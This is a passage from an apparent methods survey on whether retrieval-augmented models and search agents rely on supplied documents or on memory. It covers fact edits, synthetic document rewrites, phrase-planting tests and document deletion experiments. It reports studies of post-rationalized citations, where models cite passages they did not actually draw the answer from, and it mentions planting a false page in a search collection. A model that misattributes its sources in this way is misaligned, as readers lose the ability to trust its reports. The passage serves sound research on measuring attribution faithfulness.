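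The experimenter also needs to measure how sure the model was to begin with, by asking it for the fact without documents, several times if possible, and recording how often it gives the original value. The questions should go in separate conversations, because models follow a contradicting document less often after they have already given an answer. Word probabilities give a finer measure, but not every provider reveals them. Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% by using these probabilities to choose between its answers with and without the document. But the model then also kept its own wrong answer more often when the document was right, 8.5% compared with 2.1%.

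Checking whether a response mentions the conflict can identify some rejections directly. Mo and colleagues sorted the models' reasoning into three groups. Some responses openly questioned the treatment, for example on the grounds that cocaine would not be part of an HIV therapy. Others tried to make sense of it, for example by interpreting "SIM card" as a flat, absorbable material. The rest showed no sign that the model had noticed the conflict. Responses in the first two groups show that the model registered the edit, even if its final answer doesn't change. The third group is ambiguous because models often don't mention conflicts.

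Sorting the answers with a language model saves time but introduces another source of error, because the model can grade them against what it learned in training. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong for contradicting what it had learned, even though the answer matched the passage. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that accurately repeated the passage's recommendation of motor oil for toothache. A grader in an edit test should therefore receive both the original and the edited value, with instructions to record which one appears in the answer, not which one is true. A person should also check a sample of its decisions.

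Experimenters can make justified rejection less likely by choosing facts that the model barely knows. GPT-4o, for example, could answer only 8.8% of the news questions in ClashEval without the articles. Models readily adopt edits to facts they don't know, but this can't show whether they would ignore a document in favor of what they remember, because they have no memory that conflicts with it. Testing that requires facts that the model can state without the document, and false values that it has no strong reason to dismiss.

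## Rewriting a whole document with consistent invented facts

The rest of a page can reveal an edit, as the Washington Monument did in the passage about London. Suppose the page about the bridge says that construction began in 1927, that the work took four years and that the town celebrated the fiftieth anniversary of the opening in 1981. If an experimenter changes only the opening year, from 1931 to 1937, a careful reader can still work out the original year. An agent that reports 1931 may therefore have used the page rather than ignored it.

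In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues avoided this by replacing people, places, dates and numbers together, under rules that kept each new version consistent. They wanted to learn whether models reason worse about unfamiliar material, and whether the resulting mistakes are facts recalled from training.

### Turning an article into a template

The approach comes from tests of mathematical reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary while the reasoning stayed the same. Tighidet and colleagues made templates from 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles. They chose famous subjects, such as the Apollo program and Toyota, because models had probably learned about them in training.

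They produced the new versions in four steps:

1. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 marked the names, dates and numbers in each document, and drafted questions, answers and rules for replacing the marked items.
2. Fifteen people checked the drafts and corrected them.
3. The agent invented pronounceable names of the right type, and the researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure that the names didn't already exist.
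4. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and limits, chose the new dates and numbers.

One document, for example, reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died. The rule for this passage is:

casualties = injured + dead

The solver could change the numbers to 17, 11 and 6, but it couldn't change only the total. It also kept events in their original order and values within a limited range of the real ones, so that a historical figure would not, for example, live to be 800. Names had to match too, so if a country was renamed, the name for its people also changed.

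The researchers also looked for descriptions that would reveal the original subject despite its new name. For instance, they might replace "the greatest sprinter" with a broader description, because a model could recognize the real athlete and reject the invented name.

The annotation took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed human correction, and a later audit found another 15 questions with subtle problems. Newer models might make fewer mistakes, but if a model rewrites pages and no one checks them, some of the edits will probably be faulty.

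Each document had 12 questions, which tested four tasks: finding a stated fact, doing arithmetic, reasoning about time and drawing other inferences. Each task had one question whose answer changed with the document, one whose answer stayed the same and one whose answer was missing from the document, so the model should decline to answer it. Ten invented versions of each document gave 12,000 questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

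### Comparing the same questions

Earlier benchmarks had also compared real documents with invented ones, but often with different questions for each. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote 300 Wikipedia passages and wrote 900 new questions about them. They then compared models' scores on these questions with their scores on 900 questions from three existing datasets. Models did worse on the rewritten passages, which the researchers took as a sign that memory had inflated scores on the existing datasets.

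Tighidet and colleagues object that the new questions may simply have been harder. The design also couldn't show whether a wrong answer came from memory, because the questions about rewritten passages had no original versions with answers to compare against.

Even matched questions can mislead if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models from *GSM-Symbolic* and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. The numbers in the new problems also tended to be larger than the original ones, and after accounting for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. *MemoReason* is less exposed to both problems because it limits the range of its numbers and treats questions about the same document as related when calculating uncertainty.

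### How the models did

The nine models received one document and one question at a time, with instructions to use only the document and to give the shortest possible answer.

| Model | Accuracy on original documents | Accuracy on invented documents | Change on reasoning questions with new answers | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.8 points | 2.0% |
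| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −8.1 | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −7.8 | 2.5% |

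Accuracy on reasoning questions with new answers fell significantly for all nine models. The overall drop was smaller because it also covers questions whose answers hadn't changed and questions that couldn't be answered from the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.37 points overall, but its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%.

Familiarity can help in this test even if a model reads every document. A model that misreads a sentence in a true document may still answer correctly from memory, but memory doesn't help when the document is invented. Unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of. Tighidet and colleagues don't identify why accuracy fell, and for OLMo 3 7B Think they found no clear link between the size of the drop and how common a document's names were in the training data.

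Of the questions Claude answered correctly about the original documents, it got 5.5% wrong when the facts changed. Other answers improved. Of the questions it answered correctly about the invented documents, it had got 2.1% wrong with the original facts. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an edit, and an experimenter needs to count changes in both directions.

### Wrong answers that aren't memories

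The last column of the table gives the shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers about invented documents that would have been correct for the originals. It ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions, so most failures there were other kinds of mistakes.

In one invented document, a country called Velanthor regains its freedom in 1938 and forms a new governing council in 1949. Asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The passage closely resembles Wikipedia's introduction to France, where the corresponding years are 1944 and 1958, 14 years apart. Because its answer matched neither version, the model probably misread the passage or subtracted incorrectly. The resemblance also shows that new names don't completely disguise a well-known text.

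To calculate the reported shortcut rates, the researchers first found the fraction of each question's failed versions in which the model gave the original answer. They then averaged these fractions over all questions, counting questions without failures as zero. The shortcut rate can therefore be much lower than the share of wrong answers that match the original. If a model failed at least once on a quarter of the questions, and gave the original answer in 8% of the failures on each of them, its shortcut rate would be 2%.

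Tighidet and colleagues explain this rule in a follow-up experiment, and the main results also fit it. On questions that only required finding a stated fact, Claude's rate was 1.0% with 41 failures, and 1% of 41 is less than half an answer. Even on this reading, recall was not the main problem, because with ten versions of each question, the original answer can account for less than a fifth of any model's reasoning failures.

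An agent that does not follow an edit is not necessarily recalling the old fact. If the edited page gives 1937 for the bridge and the report gives 1934, the agent may have miscalculated, confused two dates or found 1934 elsewhere. A test that records only whether 1937 appeared would count this the same as a report giving the original date, 1931, and the memorization ratio would leave it out. The experimenter should record the wrong value and check whether it appears in another source or in the control runs.

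### Mixing real and invented facts

In another experiment, the researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of the names, dates and numbers, chosen at random, while still following the rules. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached its lowest point later, falling from 95.67% on the original documents to 91.88% at 80% replacement, before rising to 92.30%.

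Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to knowledge conflict. A partly changed document contains false statements about people and places the model knows, while a fully invented one contains little that conflicts with the model's knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Six of the seven models tested recovered by only 0.42 to 0.87 points and the seventh by 0.07, and the researchers did not show that these gains were statistically significant.

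An ordinary edit test, which puts one false fact on a familiar page, creates the same kind of conflict. But the curve can't show how often a model would adopt that fact, because it averages over many questions, including some whose answers the edits didn't affect. A document with 10% of its details replaced could produce a high average score even if the model adopted none of the changes.

A version that kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers gives a closer comparison. The shortcut rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2% for the four models tested, although it should have risen sharply if familiar names prompted models to recall old facts. Claude gave 307 wrong answers to reasoning questions in this version, compared with 325 when the names changed too. However, the prompt told the models not to use outside knowledge, an instruction that research agents usually don't get.

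The edits also affected answers that should have stayed the same. On 400 questions with unchanged answers, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's score fell from 86.5% to about 82% when only the dates and numbers changed, and OLMo 3 7B Instruct's fell from about 58% to 54% when only the names changed. Because an edit can disturb claims that don't depend on it, an experimenter should also compare some unrelated claims before and after the edit.

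### When invented names help

Unfamiliar names don't always make questions harder. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of documents from Wikidata, one with real names and one with invented ones. In the invented collection, they shifted all dates by 39 years and kept related names consistent. For example, Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, the city's namesake, became Altheon Metronis.

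When four models received all the documents they needed, plus some irrelevant ones, they scored 2.0 to 10.3 points higher with the invented names. GPT-OSS 120B, which had lost 3.4 points overall in *MemoReason*, gained 9.2 points in this test. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names let memory interfere with reading.

The scoring may also have contributed, since it measured how many words an answer shared with the expected one, and a model may know several names for a real place but only one for an invented place. Either way, the two experiments' results conflict on whether familiar names help or hurt when the documents are supplied, so the drop in *MemoReason* is not a general measure of how much models rely on memory.

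### From supplied documents to search

When the models depended on a retriever, they again did better with real names. After a single round of retrieval, GPT-5-mini scored 49.8 with real names and 24.4 with invented ones. This was partly because the retriever, which also used a language model, found fewer of the necessary documents when the names were invented. Its top five results included 45% of them, compared with 56% with real names. A low score after whole-document replacement may therefore mean that the system never found the evidence.

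Gu and colleagues also asked agents to get from one page to another by following links. With access to the page text, GPT-5-mini succeeded 52.3% of the time in the real collection and 30.6% in the invented one. In 35% of steps in the real collection, the model's reasoning included names it had not yet seen on any page. Memory can therefore influence which pages an agent reads, as well as what it writes about them.

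The models in *MemoReason* didn't search, choose between pages, write a report or cite anything. Replacing whole documents would also be awkward on the live web, where an agent that looked up an invented name like Velanthor would find no other page about it.

To avoid this problem, other researchers have built closed collections for search agents. *ReSeek* (2025) added pages about invented subjects to a copy of Wikipedia, replacing Taylor Swift, for instance, with a singer called Lila Starling. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) used only invented articles, partly to prevent agents from answering from memory.

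Such collections can show whether an agent finds and uses evidence, but not whether it follows a page that contradicts its memory, because it has no memory of Lila Starling. To test that, an experimenter has to keep the real names and make the rest of the page consistent with the edit. For the bridge, that means changing the construction dates and the anniversary to match the new opening year.

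## Planting a phrase to see whether a citation moves

The edits described so far changed the fact itself, so the model had to answer from either the page or its memory. A phrase-planting test leaves the page with the fact unchanged. The experimenter copies a few words from the model's answer into a different document that doesn't support the claim, then runs the question again. The supporting page is still there, so a model that cites the page it used should still cite it. If the model now cites the document with the copied words, those words must have caused the change.

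Wallat and colleagues designed the test to detect post-rationalization. They suspected that a model answering from memory might then look for a citation by matching words, in which case planted words should easily mislead it.

### Carl Weathers in a Nixon speech

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which ones it will cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations.

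Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the study. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and included that passage as a sixth. Command R+ gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

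They planted phrases in three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Repeat runs | Runs in which the phrase reappeared in the answer | Runs of these that cited the planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Already cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the answer no longer contained the phrase, about a third of the total. If Command R+ never cited the planted document in those runs, the rates across all runs would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

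The Nixon citation is plainly wrong, but some of the others may be easier to excuse. If a passage describes the plot of *Rocky* and ends with "Carl Weathers", a reader might read the name as a cast credit. This could partly explain why Command R+ cited relevant documents much more often than random ones.

To check whether the planted documents supported the claims, the researchers took the cases in which Command R+ had cited one and gave the model that document alone. It produced the original phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with at least 30% when it had the documents it first cited. The researchers had expected close to zero for the planted documents. Command R+ may have answered from memory in these cases, or taken the planted phrase as a hint.

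### Subtracting a control run

Wallat and colleagues didn't measure how often Command R+ would have cited the same documents without the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan added this control when they repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID came with Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth came with other web text.

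Their prompt told the model to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They discarded answers that broke this rule. Command R+ could add the Nixon passage to its existing citations, but under this rule a model has to drop the original citation to cite the planted passage.

A program took the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and added them to the end of another passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

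The wording of an answer can change between runs, so Khan and Bhuyan looked for the new sentence that most resembled the original. The two sentences had to share at least 30% of all the distinct words they contained. Under the stricter of their two outcomes, that sentence had to cite the planted passage. Under the looser one, a citation anywhere in the answer was enough. The attributable rate subtracts the control:

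attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, with the phrase) − P(model cites the passage, without the phrase)

As in the earlier study, there were three variants, and the control works differently in each:

- **Relevant but uncited passage.** Removing the four words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose the most probable next word, so it would give its original answer again. Khan and Bhuyan had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the claim, so the control rate is zero by construction.
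- **Random passage.** The program replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the phrase there. This changes two things at once, so the control needed new runs with the replacement passage but no phrase. Across all the models they tested, only 17 of 7,625 such runs (0.2%) cited the replacement.
- **Passage already cited for another sentence.** Under the looser outcome, the control rate is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage from those the answer already cited.

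These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Apart from the raw rates, the figures are percentage points after subtracting the control:

| Dataset | Relevant but uncited | Random | Already cited, looser outcome: raw rate | Already cited, looser outcome: after subtraction | Already cited, stricter outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 84.1% | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 78.9% | −21.1 | 13.0 |
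| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 82.0% | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 89.6% | −10.4 | 10.6 |

On their own, the raw rates of 79% to 90% overstate the evidence for post-rationalization, because the model cited all of these passages before anyone planted a phrase, so the rate could only fall. The stricter outcome still shows an effect, because it counts only citations for the sentence that supplied the phrase. Of the four datasets, only RAGTruth had enough questions in this variant for a reliable estimate.

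This correction doesn't directly undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for documents already cited. They describe counting citations for the planted phrase itself, which is closer to the stricter outcome.

The zero control for relevant passages reproduces the original run exactly, so it doesn't measure how often citations would change after any small edit. Small edits evidently disturb the answers, since adding four words in the variant with passages already cited made the model stop citing the passage altogether in 10% to 21% of cases. Some of the 14.0 points on Natural Questions may therefore come from general instability, with the new citation landing on the planted passage by chance. A control that adds four unrelated words would measure this.

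The results for random passages are less open to this objection. Even if a model's answer has shifted slightly, the model has little reason to cite a passage on an unrelated topic. Models almost never cited such passages in the control runs, but did so in 2% to 11% of cases with the phrase added.

### Why the rates differ so much

On Natural Questions, the rates for random passages were close, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8 points for Qwen. The rates for relevant but uncited passages were far apart, at 57% and 14.0 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase. The researchers also planted phrases only in passages that Command R+ had predicted to be relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage that their search had returned.

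They also counted every run, whether or not the phrase came back. Even with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so their return doesn't show that planting had any effect. Khan and Bhuyan didn't test Command R+, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the method.

The rate of unfaithful citations also varied between datasets. Khan and Bhuyan put it at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, but pooling the three Wikipedia datasets gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. On RAGTruth, the rate was about one in 35. The RAGTruth answers were longer and the passages came from a wider range of websites, but four datasets are too few to show which difference mattered.

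### Search agents that earn rewards for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also wanted to know whether training a model to search makes its citations more faithful. Three research teams had each trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a search agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since the agents share a starting model, differences between them and the original should come from this later training.

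None of the three scoring rules checked whether a sentence cited the right passage:

- Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, rewarded only a final answer that exactly matched the reference answer.
- *ReSearch* (2025) used the overlap between the words of the final answer and those of the reference, and also rewarded the correct format.
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, rewarded the answer, the format and the evidence. The agent copied out the evidence it had found, a second model answered from that evidence alone, and the agent earned more if the second model's answer was right.

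The R-Search reward encourages an agent to collect useful evidence, but an agent that does this and answers correctly could cite the wrong passage and still receive the full reward.

To compare each agent with the original model, Khan and Bhuyan used a difference-in-differences. The attributable rate is already a difference between runs with and without the phrase, and they subtracted one such rate from another:

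effect of training = attributable rate of the agent − attributable rate of the original model

A negative result would mean that the agent's citations followed planted phrases less often. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages, with the difference from the original model in brackets, calculated before rounding:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
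|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 (−1.2) | 14.1 (+0.1) | 14.7 (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 (+4.3) | 7.5 (−1.6) | 12.2 (+3.1) |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 (−0.9) | 13.6 (−1.2) | 18.6 (+3.8) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 (+1.3) | 3.6 (+0.8) | 5.9 (+3.0) |

The uncertainty calculation had to account for answers with several cited sentences, up to seven in some cases. Sentences from one answer share the same passages and model run, so seven of them carry less information than seven from separate answers. Treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

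Khan and Bhuyan therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Include all the cited sentences from every question drawn, with both their planted and control results.
3. Recalculate the rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

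For the original model on Natural Questions, the range was 10.4 to 17.8 points. For Search-R1 and ReSearch, every range for the difference from the original model included zero, so training on correct answers had no measurable effect on their citations.

R-Search's result was higher than the original model's on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points with a range of 1.2 to 4.8. No difference was significant when the phrase went into a random passage or when the looser outcome was used. This is fairly weak evidence that R-Search's training made its citations worse.

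Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a drop that large would halve the rate. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller but still worthwhile improvement, such as a fall from 14 points to 10. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9 points, so it could not have fallen by 7.

There was also no comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so any difference between an agent and the original, or the lack of one, reflects all of the additional training.

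### The agents couldn't search

The three agents had learned to search several times before answering. Search-R1, for example, writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them and decides whether to search again. Khan and Bhuyan switched this off and gave every model the same five passages. If the agents had searched for themselves, they would have found different passages, making it hard to separate the effects of searching from those of citing.

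This control made the agents work in an unfamiliar way. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the original model. It may have declined questions on which it would normally have searched again. If it was also most likely to cite badly on those questions, the test made its citations look better than they were.

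The experiment therefore can't show how the agents cite during an actual search. An agent may be more likely to cite the page where it found the answer if it wrote the query and opened the page itself than if it received five passages at once. But an agent that searches may have more pages to mix up.

Other teams have made the use of sources part of the reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewarded agents for correct answers, factual grounding and connecting the evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewarded agents for reasoning that matched the information they had retrieved, and its agents scored 0.853 on this measure, compared with 0.734 for Search-R1. That score measures the agent's reasoning, and an agent can reason carefully from one page but cite another.

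Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test as part of the reward, with a penalty whenever a citation moves to the passage where a phrase was planted. This would take little labor or compute, because a program can plant the phrase and check the result without a human or another model. But an agent might only learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, where their program always put them. Varying the position would make that shortcut harder to learn.

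### What a moved citation shows

When the model moved its citation from the Ledger article to the cartoon summary, Khan and Bhuyan concluded that the answer came from the model's training. It may have, since Heath Ledger's role is famous. But the model had the Ledger article both times, so it could also have taken the answer from the article and then chosen a citation by looking for similar words. In that case, the claim would depend on the article even though the citation pointed to the summary.

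Work on a model's internal components supports this second explanation. Van Dort and Heuss took the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promote citing and strengthened them by 20%. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. The process that adds a citation can therefore change while the answer stays the same. However, they were controlling whether the model cited a document at all, and a model may use a different process to choose between several documents.

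Khan and Bhuyan mention a third explanation, that the model was following instructions. Its instructions were to answer only from the passages, and after the edit one passage did contain the words of the claim. The cartoon summary was already about the Joker, and it now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a reader could easily complete. The explanation works less well for Carl Weathers in the Nixon passage. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how many of the moved citations were as easy to excuse as the Joker one.

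A moved citation is good evidence that surface wording influences which document a model cites, but it is not evidence that the claim came from memory. Testing that requires changing the fact in the supporting passage, as Abbas and colleagues did. They found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, which Khan and Bhuyan also tested, the figure was 8.2%.

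These rates also depend on the edit. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Some of what Abbas and colleagues counted as memory was therefore probably justified rejection of the false date. Their first estimate for this model, 18.7%, was too high because they had changed the dates in the text of the passages but not in the titles, where the model could still read the original. The similarity between that estimate and the lower rates from phrase planting was a coincidence.

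Comparing 8.2% with the 14.0 points on Natural Questions gives a rough idea of how much the two tests differ. If both rates applied to the same claims, and every claim from memory had a citation that moved, about two fifths of the moved citations would still belong to claims that followed the passages. The real overlap could be larger or smaller, because the experiments used different questions and prompts. Changing the fact can also miss some reliance on memory, since a model may answer from memory when a passage agrees with it but follow the passage when the two conflict.

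Running both tests on the same claims would show more than either test alone. If changing "Heath Ledger" in the supporting article changed the answer, and planting his name in the cartoon summary moved the citation, the model would be using the article but choosing its citation by wording. If the citation moved but the answer stayed the same, post-rationalization would be a much more likely explanation.

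A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source either. A model could answer from memory, then carefully compare the passages and cite the one that best supports its answer. A phrase planted in another passage wouldn't change that citation.

In a system like Anthropic's, where a CitationAgent adds citations in a separate step, a phrase planted after the report is finished could affect only that agent. The test could show that the CitationAgent relies too much on shared wording, but not whether the subagents had found the facts on those pages.

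## Adding or removing one document during an agent's search

The search agents in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment worked from five fixed passages. An agent that runs its own searches chooses what to look for, which results to read and when to stop, and it bases each choice on what it has read so far. Changing one document can therefore change the final answer even if the agent doesn't use that document when writing the answer.

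*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put her name in its next query and found the party on another page. If an experimenter had changed the name in the first passage, the agent would probably have looked up someone else, and its answer could have been wrong even though the page it cited was genuine.

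Early documents can also steer an agent towards one side of an argument. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of searches with Open Deep Research, a public agent. Both searches in a pair began with the same query and covered the same documents, but one ranked supporting evidence first and the other ranked opposing evidence first. By the fourth round, the agent had issued different queries in 63.9% of the pairs and selected different sequences of documents in 75.0%.

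Xiao and colleagues' own method, CESS, uses the few documents an agent read to estimate what the whole collection supports. They prove that such an estimate can't also show how the ranking affected the agent. If the method works, it gives the same result for both searches in a pair, which hides the difference in what the agent read. To measure that difference, an experimenter has to change one search and compare it with the other.

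Searches also diverge when nobody changes anything. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one cybersecurity prompt to Google's deep research agent ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses that both reports cited by the number that either one cited. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports of that length would have about two in common. This was one prompt to one system, and the measure may understate the overlap because two addresses can lead to the same source. Still, if an experimenter edited a cited page and ran this agent again, the new report probably wouldn't cite that page, whatever the edit was.

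### The total effect and the effect on the writing

After an edit, an experimenter can rerun the agent's search from the start. This measures the total effect of the edit, including any change in what the agent searches for, what it reads and when it stops. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep everything the agent gathered the first time, change the fact in the saved text and have the model regenerate only the answer. This measures the effect on the writing alone.

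Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect on clots could be small even if its direct effect is harmful.

For the edit test, let Y be 1 if the report adopts the edited value and 0 if it doesn't. The first item in brackets is the version of the page, and the second is everything else the agent gathered:

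total effect = average of Y(edited page, new search) − average of Y(original page, original search)

writing-only effect = average of Y(edited page, original search) − average of Y(original page, original search)

Pearl calls the second quantity a natural direct effect. It is usually hard to measure in medicine because it requires testing the same patient with and without the treatment. With an AI agent, an experimenter can replay a saved search with and without the document as often as needed.

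Either effect can be larger. Suppose the page about the bridge now gives 1937, and no other page in the saved search gives an opening year. The writer will probably use 1937. In a new search, the agent might check this unexpected date and find 1931 elsewhere, so the total effect would be smaller. In the Hawaii example, the total effect could be larger. The saved search still includes the page about Lingle's party, so the writer could answer correctly despite the edit, while in a new search the agent would research the wrong person.

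In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested only the writing stage, changing how documents were presented without changing their facts. They saved every message and search result while a GPT-5.4 agent researched 129 everyday questions. For 113 of the questions, they picked two documents from the same search that appeared to support the same fact. They then swapped the documents' order, or gave one document headings and lists instead of continuous prose, and had the model write its final answer again. A program checked that nothing else in the saved search had changed.

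In the original answers, the model cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and a further test on separate questions found no increase. Much of the original gap probably arose because search engines rank better pages higher. The comparison is imperfect, though, because swapping two documents often moves them fewer places than going from fifth to first.

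The version with headings and lists received 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version. An experimenter who edits a fact should therefore keep the page's layout the same.

The writing also varied when its inputs stayed the same. Selvam and Ghosh generated a second set of answers for a sample of the saved searches, and 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed. Freezing the search removes one source of variation, but a test of the writing alone still needs control runs.

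### Deleting each document in turn

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wanted to know which documents a search depends on. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. Each search found 50 paragraphs by matching keywords, a second model reordered them, and the agent saw the top ten, except any it had already read. The 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which most questions require facts from two articles.

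For every document the agent had read, the researchers restored the run to the step where the document appeared, deleted it and let the agent carry on. They compared the new run with the original in three ways:

- how much worse the final answer was;
- how much worse the next query was at finding the supporting articles;
- how many extra turns the agent needed.

They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values they had observed, and added the three together. The first two differences ranged from −1 to 1 and the third from −2 to 3. A document whose deletion changed nothing therefore scores:

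(0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 1)/2 + (0 + 2)/5 = 1.4

Any document above 1.4 counted as useful to the search. This threshold is low, because a document can pass it just by saving the agent one turn.

To measure how useful each document appeared on its own, the researchers gave a model only that document and the question, and recorded how much the answer improved. This improvement was almost unrelated to the document's effect during the agent's search. Across 23,322 observations, the rank correlation was −0.026 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Search-engine scores predicted the effect no better, with a correlation of −0.016.

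About 36% of the documents were useful to the search but appeared useless on their own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against treating this as a separate finding, because only 3.3% of documents appeared useful on their own and 36.85% were useful to the search. Even if the two measures were unrelated, 0.967 × 36.85%, or 35.6%, of documents would fall into this group.

The comparison works only if the deletion is the main difference between the two runs. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the researchers made theirs always choose the most probable word and used identical hardware throughout. Commercial models' answers can still vary under that setting, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Xiao and colleagues kept some randomness but used the same random numbers for both searches in a pair. They also stored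 the model's response to each input, so identical inputs always produced identical responses.

Neither method accounts for a model that overreacts to small changes. Deleting any paragraph alters the input, and a small model may then word its next query differently for no good reason. This seems to have happened often, since the typical deletion changed nothing and, on average, deletions slightly improved the final answers and next queries. Some documents may therefore have counted as useful only by chance, which would also push the correlation towards zero. Replacing a document with an irrelevant one of similar length would give some idea of how much any change disturbs the agent.

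The explanation in the Hawaii example has better support. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. But the researchers couldn't confirm that the names in the first group came mainly from the documents with hidden usefulness.

### Adding one page with a false answer

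*DRNoise* (2026) tested the opposite change, adding one false page to a collection that an agent could search. Its 100 tasks cover ten kinds of reasoning, such as comparing dates, ranking candidates and adding up costs. In each task, two separate sets of records, called routes, lead to the right answer, but no single record states it.

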